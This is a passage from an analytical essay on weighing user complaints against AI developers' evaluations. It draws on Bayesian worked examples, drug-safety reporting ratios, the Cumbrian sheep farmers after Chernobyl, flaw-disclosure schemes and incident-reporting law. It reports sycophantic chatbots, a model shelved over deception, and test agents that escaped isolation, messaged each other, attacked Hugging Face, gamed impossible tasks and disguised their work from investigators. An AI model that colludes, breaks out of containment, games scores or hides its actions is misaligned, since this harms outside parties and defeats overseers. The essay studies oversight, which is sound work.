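The complaint about fair treatment also had some basis. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so people who thought they were no longer always talking to GPT-4o were right. OpenAI had announced the switching earlier that month as a safety measure. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had also asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and a member of OpenAI's technical staff later posted that he hoped the model "dies soon". The most common theme in Wu's sample was how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it, so these users, like the Cumbrian farmers, were judging the institution as well as the product.

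The emotional reasons are harder to weigh. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, reports that users called the newer ones "cold" and "soulless". If its title is right, those users were reacting to something other than a loss of empathy. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

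This argument has some merit, because people in the experiments often mistook flattery for good advice. As a general rule, though, it would let a developer dismiss any complaint about a popular model by treating users' loyalty as a symptom. That would repeat the deficit model, with users dismissed as dependent rather than ignorant. An adult who says that GPT-4o helped them through a bereavement is the best available witness to how it felt and how losing the model affected them. They are a weaker witness to whether it made them more isolated, and they can't know what it did to other people. OpenAI could have accepted what these users said about the loss, given them longer notice and help moving their work, and still retired the model because of the risk to others.

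### What became of OpenAI's promises?

In its longer account of the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities.

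OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception, is the clearest sign that the first promise has had an effect. But formal tests supported that decision, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a few testers again had a bad feeling about a model with excellent scores.

The evidence on sycophancy itself is indirect. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. That counts against the fear that competition for users would steadily increase flattery. But it isn't evidence that flattery fell much, or that OpenAI's new tests had any effect.

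The promises in the first account may not help much. Offering a choice of personalities won't protect people who choose the flattering one, as most did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy months later may still be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. On 360 prompts written to tempt a chatbot into taking over people's judgement, choosing the answers with the best scores hardly changed how common such behaviour was. So a developer can stop training directly on raw ratings and still have a reward that does little to discourage the problem.

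In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that the suits concern how ChatGPT earns people's trust, responds to vulnerable users and protects children.

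## How much should user reports count against a clean evaluation?

When complaints surge, a developer should think a fault more likely. How much a clean evaluation should then reassure the developer depends on whether the evaluation could have detected what users describe. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how much difference this makes.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new versions of a model, 50, or 5%, have a real fault. Complaints surge for 60% of the faulty versions and, perhaps because of rumours, for about 10% of the sound ones. That makes 30 surges over faulty versions and 95 over sound ones, so a developer facing a surge should put the chance of a real fault at 30 in 125, or 24%. Most surges are still false alarms, but a fault is nearly five times as likely as it was before the complaints.

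The same calculation is quicker with odds:

*odds of a fault after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a fault / chance of it without one)*

The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. A surge of reports is six times as likely with a fault as without one, so the odds become 6 to 19, which is again a probability of 24%.

The developer now runs an evaluation that passes 95% of sound models, and the model passes. If the evaluation misses this fault 70% of the time, 21 of the 30 faulty versions would pass, along with about 90 of the 95 sound ones. The chance of a fault falls only to 19%. If the evaluation misses the fault 10% of the time, only 3 faulty versions would pass, and the chance falls to 3%.

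| Chance that the evaluation misses the fault | Chance of a fault if the model passes | Chance of a fault if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 85% |
| 70% | 19% | 65% |
| 95% | 24% | 24% |

An evaluation that misses the fault 95% of the time passes faulty and sound models equally often, so the developer learns nothing from it. Anthropic was close to this position with Claude Code's idle-session bug, because a test without an hour's pause would have been very unlikely to catch it. An evaluation that misses the fault 70% of the time is still worth running, because if a model failed it, the chance of a fault would rise to 65%.

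Running the same evaluation again doesn't help much. If the evaluation misses the fault because none of its tasks resembles what users were doing, it will miss the fault every time. A developer that ran the 70% evaluation ten times and treated the results as independent would lower its estimate from 24% to about 1.5%, when the right figure was still close to 19%. If its starting figure of 5% came from versions that had already passed this evaluation, the developer would also be counting the same evidence twice.

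A developer can estimate these figures from its own history. Using its release dates and its record of which versions turned out to be faulty, it can count how often complaints surged after faulty releases and after sound ones. To find out how often an evaluation misses a fault, it can put a known fault into a copy of the model and see whether the evaluation detects it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers planted flaws in medical prediction models and had a language model look for them.

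### When to investigate and when to act

A developer doesn't have to believe its users before it looks into what they report. Say that missing a real fault costs 20 times as much as an inquiry, and that an inquiry would find the fault. If *p* is the chance of a fault, the developer should investigate when

*p × 20 > 1, so p > 5%*

An inquiry is well worth opening after the insensitive evaluation, when the probability of a fault is 19%, but not after the sensitive one, when it is 3%. If inquiries find only half of all real faults, the threshold for opening one doubles from 5% to 10%.

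Withdrawing a model takes stronger evidence, because people may have built their work around it. If withdrawing a sound model costs as much as 30 inquiries, the developer should do so when

*p × 20 > (1 − p) × 30, so p > 60%*

At 19%, then, the developer should keep the model in use and start an inquiry. Its engineers might write a new test based on the complaints, one that misses the fault 10% of the time and passes 95% of sound models. If the model fails this test, the chance of a fault rises to 81% and the developer should withdraw it. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2% and the developer can stop. (This assumes that the new test's mistakes have nothing to do with the old one's.)

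Both thresholds fall when the fault could do serious harm. If missing it would be as bad as running 1,000 inquiries, the developer should investigate when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1% and withdraw the model when it exceeds about 3%. The surge of complaints alone would then justify withdrawal, before anyone had found a cause. Milder steps need less evidence because they do less harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI took one in April 2025 when it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions before restoring the old version.

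*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between responses. In one example, officials receive unusually many reports of one side effect after a vaccination, so they do more research and notify the people concerned. In a second, hypothetical example, many users report that a new version of ChatGPT is dangerously sycophantic, and OpenAI restores the previous version.

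The thresholds also depend on whose losses the developer counts. The developer pays for the inquiry, but users bear most of the loss from a missed fault, just as the farmers, not the ministry, had to find grass for the unsold lambs in 1986. Suppose that 18 of the 20 units fall on users and 2 on the company. If the company counts only its own losses, it will wait until a fault is 50% likely before it investigates, although counting users' losses too would justify an inquiry at 5%.

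### What weakens reports

A surge in complaints is good evidence of a fault only if it would be unlikely without one. Suppose a well-known programmer has just announced that a model has got worse, and that such an announcement would set off a surge 40% of the time even if the model were sound. The surge then raises the chance of a fault only from 5% to 7%, even though the complaints might look the same as in the first example.

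One reason for caution is that users may copy each other's reports. If a single report doubles the odds of a fault, three independent reports multiply them by eight, but three reports repeating the same viral post only double them. Engineers can check whether a report is independent by looking for details a copyist wouldn't have, such as a session file or a date that doesn't match the original post.

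The people who complain have also selected themselves. Dai and colleagues point out that social media brings out the problems that make good posts. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 affected nearly everyone and was often funny or alarming to read about. A fault that garbles dosage tables for a few hundred pharmacists would attract much less attention. Self-selection can therefore hide a fault as well as exaggerate one. Users may also not know how to report a problem, or may find it too much trouble. In the worked example, 20 faulty versions and 855 sound ones cause no surge in complaints. The chance of a fault when there is no surge is therefore 2.3%, down from 5%, which is only modest reassurance.

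Rising expectations can also make users think that a model has declined. The best check is to rerun old prompts several times each and have someone compare the old and new answers without knowing which are which. The developer can also look at how many people complained in periods when it had changed nothing, but it has to be sure that no part of the product had changed. In March 2026 Anthropic could confirm that the systems running its models were sound while users were struggling with changes to Claude Code.

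Reports from a campaign are not independent and may not describe any failure. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with bad reviews, and the risk that some people will submit false reports to manipulate the result. Counting accounts instead of posts helps, since campaigners tend to post many times. But a campaign's claims can still be true. The #keep4o campaigners, for example, were right that ChatGPT sometimes switched them to another model.

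### A ratio from drug safety

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura (2025), in *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis*, explain that trials before a drug's approval leave doubt about rare or delayed reactions, so regulators go on collecting reports of suspected reactions from patients and health workers. These reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so researchers compare them with other reports. They often use the reporting odds ratio, which measures whether a complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

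The method would work for AI models too. Suppose a developer has 1,000 reports about its new model, 40 of them about deleted files, and 5,000 reports about its other models, 50 of them about deleted files.

| | Deleted files | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| New model | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 |
| Other models | *c* = 50 | *d* = 4,950 |

*reporting odds ratio = ad / bc = (40 × 4,950) / (960 × 50) ≈ 4.1*

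*A real-world disproportionality analysis of mepolizumab*, a study of an asthma drug, gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

*e^(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))*

In the example, the interval runs from 2.7 to 6.3. The asthma study counted a result as a signal when the lower end of the interval was above 1 and there were more than three cases, so the reports of deleted files would easily qualify.

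The ratio does not show that the new model is four times as likely to delete files. If the new model and the others had each handled 10 million sessions, users reported deleted files 4 times per million sessions with the new model and 5 times per million with the others. The ratio is high because users had far fewer other complaints about the new model. *Bone fracture as a novel immune-related adverse event with immune checkpoint inhibitors* states that the ratio indicates a higher risk of an adverse event (AE) being reported, "not a risk of AE occurrence".

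*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports that these ratios had only a moderate to weak correlation with the relative risks found in clinical studies, even for the kinds of reaction best suited to the comparison. A high ratio is a reason to investigate one complaint before another, but it doesn't measure how often the failure happens.

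Duplicates can create a signal where there is none. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that a patient, a doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same reaction, and that news coverage, social media and lawsuits affect how much people report. If 30 of the 40 reports of deleted files were duplicates, removing them would lower the ratio to about 1.0. A campaign about something else can hide a real signal. If 3,000 people wrote in to object to the new model's tone, the ratio for deleted files would also be 1.0, even if all 40 users had lost files. A developer would have to remove duplicates first and then calculate the ratio with and without the campaign's reports.

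People also tend to report problems they have already heard of. *Drug-induced interstitial lung disease* lists among the weaknesses of such data that well-known side effects are over-reported and mild cases under-reported. Many reports also lack basic details, such as the dose or the patient's other medicines. The equivalents for AI are the model version, settings and prompt, but the developer can often look these up, which gives it an advantage over a drug regulator. It also knows roughly how many sessions each model handled, so it can calculate reports per million sessions. That isn't the failure rate, because nobody knows what share of failures users report.

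A problem that affects only some people may also not show up in an overall figure. Dai and colleagues describe how doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccinations. Only a later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk seemed to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think researchers would have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start. A developer could break down user reports by language, country or the software people use with the model.

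### Farmers and users as witnesses

The weight of a report also depends on who makes it, and the Cumbrian farmers were unusually good witnesses.

| | Hill farmers | Users of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A craft passed down over generations | Anything from a first attempt to years of daily professional use |
| Shared standards | Broad agreement on when a ewe is losing condition | Frequent disagreement about what a good answer is |
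| Repeated observation | The same fells year after year | The same prompt many times in an hour, though the model may change |
| Numbers | About 150 farms in the smaller Cumbrian zone | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Stake | The farm's income and next year's flock | Anything from a livelihood to a moment's annoyance |

Complaints are harder to interpret when a product has many users. If 500 million people use a chatbot each week and one in 100,000 complains about a fault that isn't there, the developer will get 5,000 mistaken complaints a week. In Cumbria, 15 farmers with the same complaint would have been a tenth of those in the restricted zone. Their complaints would be better evidence than those of the 5,000 users, unless the users' reports had something specific in common.

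A large stake makes people watch closely, but it also gives them a reason to slant what they say. The farmers kept quiet about Sellafield partly because they had lambs to sell and neighbours who worked there. A programmer who persuaded an employer to pay for a coding assistant may be slow to admit that it fails, while one who wants a refund may be quick to say that it does. Complaining online is also much easier than speaking up at a public meeting in front of the officials who test your sheep. The farmers therefore had more doubts than officials realised, whereas online complaints may suggest more doubt than users actually have.

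The best witnesses among users are people who do the same skilled work every day and find out when the result is wrong. Dai and colleagues discuss clinicians who use an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. The clinicians have to correct its notes, so their edits record its mistakes. The edits might show, for example, that the scribe tends to make errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. Someone who asks a chatbot one legal question and never sees a lawyer is a much weaker witness, because they may never find out if the answer was wrong.

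Users can also change one word of a prompt and try again, whereas the farmers couldn't rerun the summer of 1986 without the fallout. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that helps ordinary people look for bias in programs that generate images from text. Of the 164 reports they submitted, 74% compared the results of different prompts. In one case, users put the images for "Indian people" beside those for "Pakistani people" and saw that the second set was of much worse quality. Either set alone might have passed as an average result. Practitioners who build such systems looked at these reports and said they would like to use side-by-side comparisons in their own work with users.

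### What exactly is the user claiming?

Suppose a translator writes to an AI developer: "Since the update it has been dropping footnotes when I paste in long Polish contracts. You have obviously switched to a cheaper model, and I can't use it for work any more." The developer should believe some parts of this message much more readily than others.

The translator saw the symptom, missing footnotes, and can read both documents, so the developer should take the report seriously even before an engineer has reproduced the failure. Failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that it didn't happen. If the model drops footnotes in one attempt out of 20, an engineer who tries ten times still has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

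A check of average behaviour can mislead in the same way. In the study with planted flaws, researchers compared the auditors' reports with the medical model's average behaviour, and 655 reports failed the check. When the researchers re-examined these, 63% described an effect that did appear on average and was at least half as large as reported, but was too small to pass. Another 12% were accurate for at least one patient in 20, and the researchers could not find the effects described in the remaining 25%. The auditors were language models rather than people, and some of the effects they found may have been too small to matter. Still, a developer that dismissed every report it couldn't confirm on average would have discarded many accurate observations.

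The translator deserves the most weight on the conditions of use, here long Polish contracts, because people know what they use a model for better than its developer does. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites research in which ordinary users found failures that experts had overlooked, especially failures that appear only in certain contexts or when people use a system in ways testers hadn't anticipated. It also says that no fixed group of people can test everything that users might type into such a system. A lack of reports about Polish contracts therefore would not mean that the model translates them well.

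This detail also helps the developer judge how much weight to give its clean evaluation. If the evaluation contained no long Polish documents, it would probably miss the fault nearly every time, and the clean result should hardly change anyone's mind. If it contained hundreds of them and checked the footnotes, the translator may have run into something unusual. The developer can check this by reading its test set, which takes much less time than a full inquiry.

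The developer should give the least weight to the theory about a cheaper model. Many faults could make footnotes disappear, and the translator can't see the servers. Users who blamed Anthropic's server load in 2025 were close to one of the real causes, but they couldn't have known that from their conversations. The theory may still contain a useful clue, because "since the update" gives a date that an engineer can compare with a list of changes. The developer has much better evidence about the cause, but it has an interest in the answer, so its denial deserves less weight when nobody else can check it.

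The translator is the best authority on whether the fault has made the model useless for this work. That judgment should affect the developer's estimate of the harm from missing the fault, and therefore how soon it investigates, but it doesn't make the fault more likely to exist. A complaint that a fault ruins legal documents might mean that missing it is as bad as making 100 inquiries rather than 20, which would lower the threshold for investigating from 5% to 1%. But one user can't weigh the loss against what other people gain from the new version.

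### Failures that users can't see

All of this assumes that a fault causes complaints, but some of the most serious faults don't. A person drafting a letter won't notice that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and someone who wants the weapon won't report that the model was too helpful. If complaints are equally likely with and without the fault, their absence doesn't change the probability of a fault, however many users there are.

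In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the disclosure led to a less favourable rating of its past safety against known chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic still rated the risk no worse than low. Users complain about filters mostly when they block something harmless, so a filter that fails to block something dangerous would, if anything, reduce complaints.

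Users also can't see what AI agents do inside a developer's own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let investigators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, and the research group Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been trying to get a passing score on tasks that were impossible to do properly. The public wasn't using these agents, so user reports could not have revealed how they were working together.

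Even METR's investigators had trouble seeing everything. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, each extremely long, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to supply more complete data after they had pointed out gaps. It could also remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again affected its wording. Readers should allow for that stake as they would for a farmer's or a programmer's.

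Outside experts can also correct a developer's assessment when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other risks, the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that its own research had sped up by less than a factor of two, but in a private version it was less certain and thought the true figure might already be higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

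Customers couldn't have noticed this, because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. As Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Anthropic's employees were using the unreleased models, but they too could judge their own work better than the company's overall progress. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and most of its team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

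An outside review, like an evaluation, should count as evidence only about problems it could have found. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Such reviewers can find a weak argument, but they have little chance of noticing a test result that the company left out. METR had a much better chance of finding something wrong in its November work on the pace of research, because it had internal measurements and interviews with staff, although it didn't try the unreleased models itself. The public, however, can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most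 informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

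## What arrangements let user reports correct an official assessment?

From August 1986, Cumbrian farmers could stand beside the inspector whose readings decided whether their sheep could go for slaughter. They helped with the work and discussed the results. Nisbet describes how this grew into what radiation-protection specialists call co-expertise, in which experts and affected people measure, interpret and decide together. The process took years, and in Cumbria it worked much better for measuring and interpreting than for making decisions.

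### What eventually worked in Cumbria

Live testing was a nuisance for farmers, who had to give the local ministry office at least five days' notice of a sale, then gather the sheep and wait with them. The extra handling also left the animals in worse condition. But the readings kept shoppers confident in the lamb, and Nisbet says that taking part gave farmers back their dignity. Farmers also widely accepted the summer surveys that could permanently free a farm from restrictions, since a flock that passed at the worst time of year gave them little reason to worry about the rest of the year.

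Some scientists stayed for several days and chatted with farmers about their research. Farmers came to see the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose scientists lived in the area, as independent and plain-speaking. Talking with farmers made the scientists more credible, even though it revealed how much was uncertain. Officials in 1986 had assumed that lay people couldn't handle uncertainty, so they tried to sound sure, which probably lost them trust.

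Collins and Evans later suggested a sociologist or a Greenpeace scientist as a go-between, but the farmers relied on people they already knew, such as union representatives, auctioneers and the ministry's own local staff. These people advised them on selling lambs under the restrictions and on compensation paperwork. The union also won payments for the lower price of marked sheep and for the time testing took.

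In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body, asked farmers, landowners, conservation bodies and government departments what might replace the testing. The options included improving the fell pasture, giving lambs clean feed, testing at market, and dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a pigment that reduces the caesium they absorb. Farmers or others objected to many of these because they would harm sensitive landscapes, spoil the lamb's organic image or cost too much for the good they would do, so the testing continued.

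Nisbet thinks this dialogue worked well, though she co-wrote the reports on it and so is judging her own work. It stopped officials from imposing another remedy that made sense only to radiation scientists. But for twenty years the discussions were about how to apply the limit of 1,000 Bq/kg, which Nisbet writes was "retained without question". That changed only after 2007, when the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which advises governments on radiation safety, began to publish the guidance that favoured looking at actual doses.

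In August 2010 the Food Standards Agency discussed its new dose assessment at a workshop with farmers, unions, meat promoters and radiation experts. Participants rejected lighter testing, such as checking 10% of the sheep in each movement, and agreed that how consumers saw the risk mattered most. A public consultation in November 2011 drew 15 responses, according to Wearne, including four from farmers in the restricted area, where 335 farms remained. The agency made no substantial changes to its impact assessment afterwards, but it planned its publicity with the unions and the meat industry because farmers had warned about the reputation of Welsh lamb. Farmers therefore had more influence over how the controls ended than over the decision to end them, and their distrust of central government persisted.

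### Reporting a flaw to a developer

Most proposals for AI borrow from software security. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security hole tells the software's maker first and goes public only after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar process for flaws in machine-learning models, including flaws unrelated to security.

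*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The table compares four of these systems with the new form the researchers built. Bugcrowd and HackerOne are companies that handle security reports for others, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of security holes to the companies affected.

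| | Anthropic, through HackerOne | OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | CERT Coordination Center | AI Incident Database | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | Any | Any | Any |
| Problems covered | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
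| Required answers | 5 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Shares or coordinates reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each developer decides which reports its scheme will consider. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability scheme. Forgetfulness in a coding assistant isn't a vulnerability, so most of the developers' schemes would not have covered the complaints that exposed the faults in Claude Code. Those complaints belonged in ordinary product feedback, where users know even less about who will read them.

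To fix a fault, engineers need to know which version of the model the person used, where they were, and whether they reached it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most report forms have a field only for the model's name or a box for anything else. These details would have helped in April 2026, when the faults in Claude Code didn't affect developers who connected to Anthropic's models directly.

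The researchers also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw. Someone who wants to tell every affected company has to fill in a different form for each. With FLARE-AI, the reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter can then keep the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests disclosure centres where Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of one of its models.

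Security researchers have tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and its designers fixed the problems the researchers ran into. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner. FLARE-AI doesn't oblige a developer to reply, whereas a Cumbrian farmer who doubted a reading could ask the inspector about it on the spot.

### Incident databases and user audits

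Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors need far less technical detail than a security team would. They publish incidents but, in the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, don't coordinate with other organisations. The developer has no duty to respond. A public record still lets the next person with the same problem find out that it has happened before, and helps journalists and regulators look for patterns. It can't provide a failure rate, for the same reasons that drug-safety reports can't.

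Ordinary users can also run their own tests. Hong Shen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon named this "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. One of the best-known cases began in September 2020, when Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to keep white faces more often than Black ones. They posted long images with one face at each end to see which the software would crop out. Twitter answered that it had tested for bias before release and found none.

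The users' images were poor evidence of how often this happened, since the most striking results got the most attention. But their comparison was a better test than Twitter's own, and anyone could repeat it. Twitter did so on a large scale, and in 2021 it reported a difference from equal treatment of 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. These gaps were smaller than the viral examples suggested, but they were real, and Twitter moved away from automatic cropping. WeAudit, the tool for comparing generated images side by side, gives users a more organised way to run this kind of test.

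### Searching conversations

A developer can also look for failures without waiting for complaints. Software sorts conversations by subject or type of problem, and staff see totals instead of people's messages. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules.

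These last two shares amount to at most about 25 and 5 conversations. Chance alone could easily double or halve the smaller figure in another week. The totals also went out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of American conversations were about elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share. People were also much more likely to ask for help choosing when the contest was obscure, such as an election for a judge.

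Conversation analysis is most useful together with user reports, because developers learn from the reports what to search for. Suppose users report that a model drops footnotes, which it does in 1 conversation in 10,000. The analysis software finds every case but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 real failures and about 1,000 false ones. If the developer counted every flagged conversation as a failure, it would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 11.

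It can do better by comparing the totals before and after an update, because the false alarms should be about equally common in both. If the fault is new, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The typical chance variation in such a difference is

*√(1,000 + 1,100) ≈ 46*

The rise of 100 is a little over twice the typical variation, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With ten million conversations on each side of the update, the rise would be nearly seven times the typical variation, and chance would be a very poor explanation. A developer with that much traffic could confirm a rare fault without anyone reading a private message, provided people hadn't changed what they used the model for.

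However, users can't start such a search or check its result. The analysis of election conversations shows what people asked Claude, but not how often Claude answered correctly.

### The chatbot election test

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes outside research for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that tested answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

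In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

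Anthropic had run its own test before the election, using more than 200 prompts in three versions each, to measure how often Claude searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. The company took this to show that people asking about the midterms were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a model can search the web, find last year's deadline and repeat it. As with the caesium forecast, the measurement may have been accurate, but it didn't show voters whether the answers they got were correct.

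Anthropic disputed the conditions of the outside test, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The company said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results through the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

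Anthropic's objection was reasonable, because the instructions around a model can change its answers, but it was not new. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes Meta's reply to a similar test in 2024, that the public would not use the model the testers had chosen. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the developer interface later. By 2026 the company had known about the difference between the chatbot and the developer interface for two years. People who use Claude through another company's product may also get it without the safeguards, so wrong answers through those products matter too.

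The two sides could settle the question with a fairly small test, putting the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and having people grade the answers without knowing which interface produced them. If one interface got a third of its answers wrong and the other a fifth, about 170 questions through each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An outside tester can avoid the dispute by testing the versions that voters use, as States United's *AI and Elections* did with ChatGPT and Google's AI.

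The nonprofit's test also had an external validity problem. People type short phrases into Google but may give a chatbot more detail, such as their county and whether they have already registered. Anthropic is well placed to find out how much this matters by grading Claude's answers to a sample of real voters' questions. In its December review, it instead headed one section "Our safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, and misuse remained rare". Pointing people to good sources is useful, but it doesn't make Claude's own answers correct.

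### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and applied in stages since then, contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Such incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to tell the national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. But Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has delayed the main deadline for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. This probably postpones incident reporting for most of them too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act will take full effect only in 2028.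 Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes merely bought time.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots. Their developers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the delay didn't affect the office's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and social media, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report them.

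Neither article lets a member of the public file an official incident report. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account. But a decline in a chatbot's performance would not usually break the Act, so its users would usually have no grounds for a complaint.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers of the most powerful models must report such an incident to the same office within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's.

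SB 53 also defines these incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Claude Code's loss of memory would not qualify under either law. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 would also fall outside SB 53, though a suicide that a chatbot had helped to cause could be a serious incident under the European rules. For most user complaints, then, a developer's only obligations are those it has accepted voluntarily, such as the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made after their failures.

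### Objections

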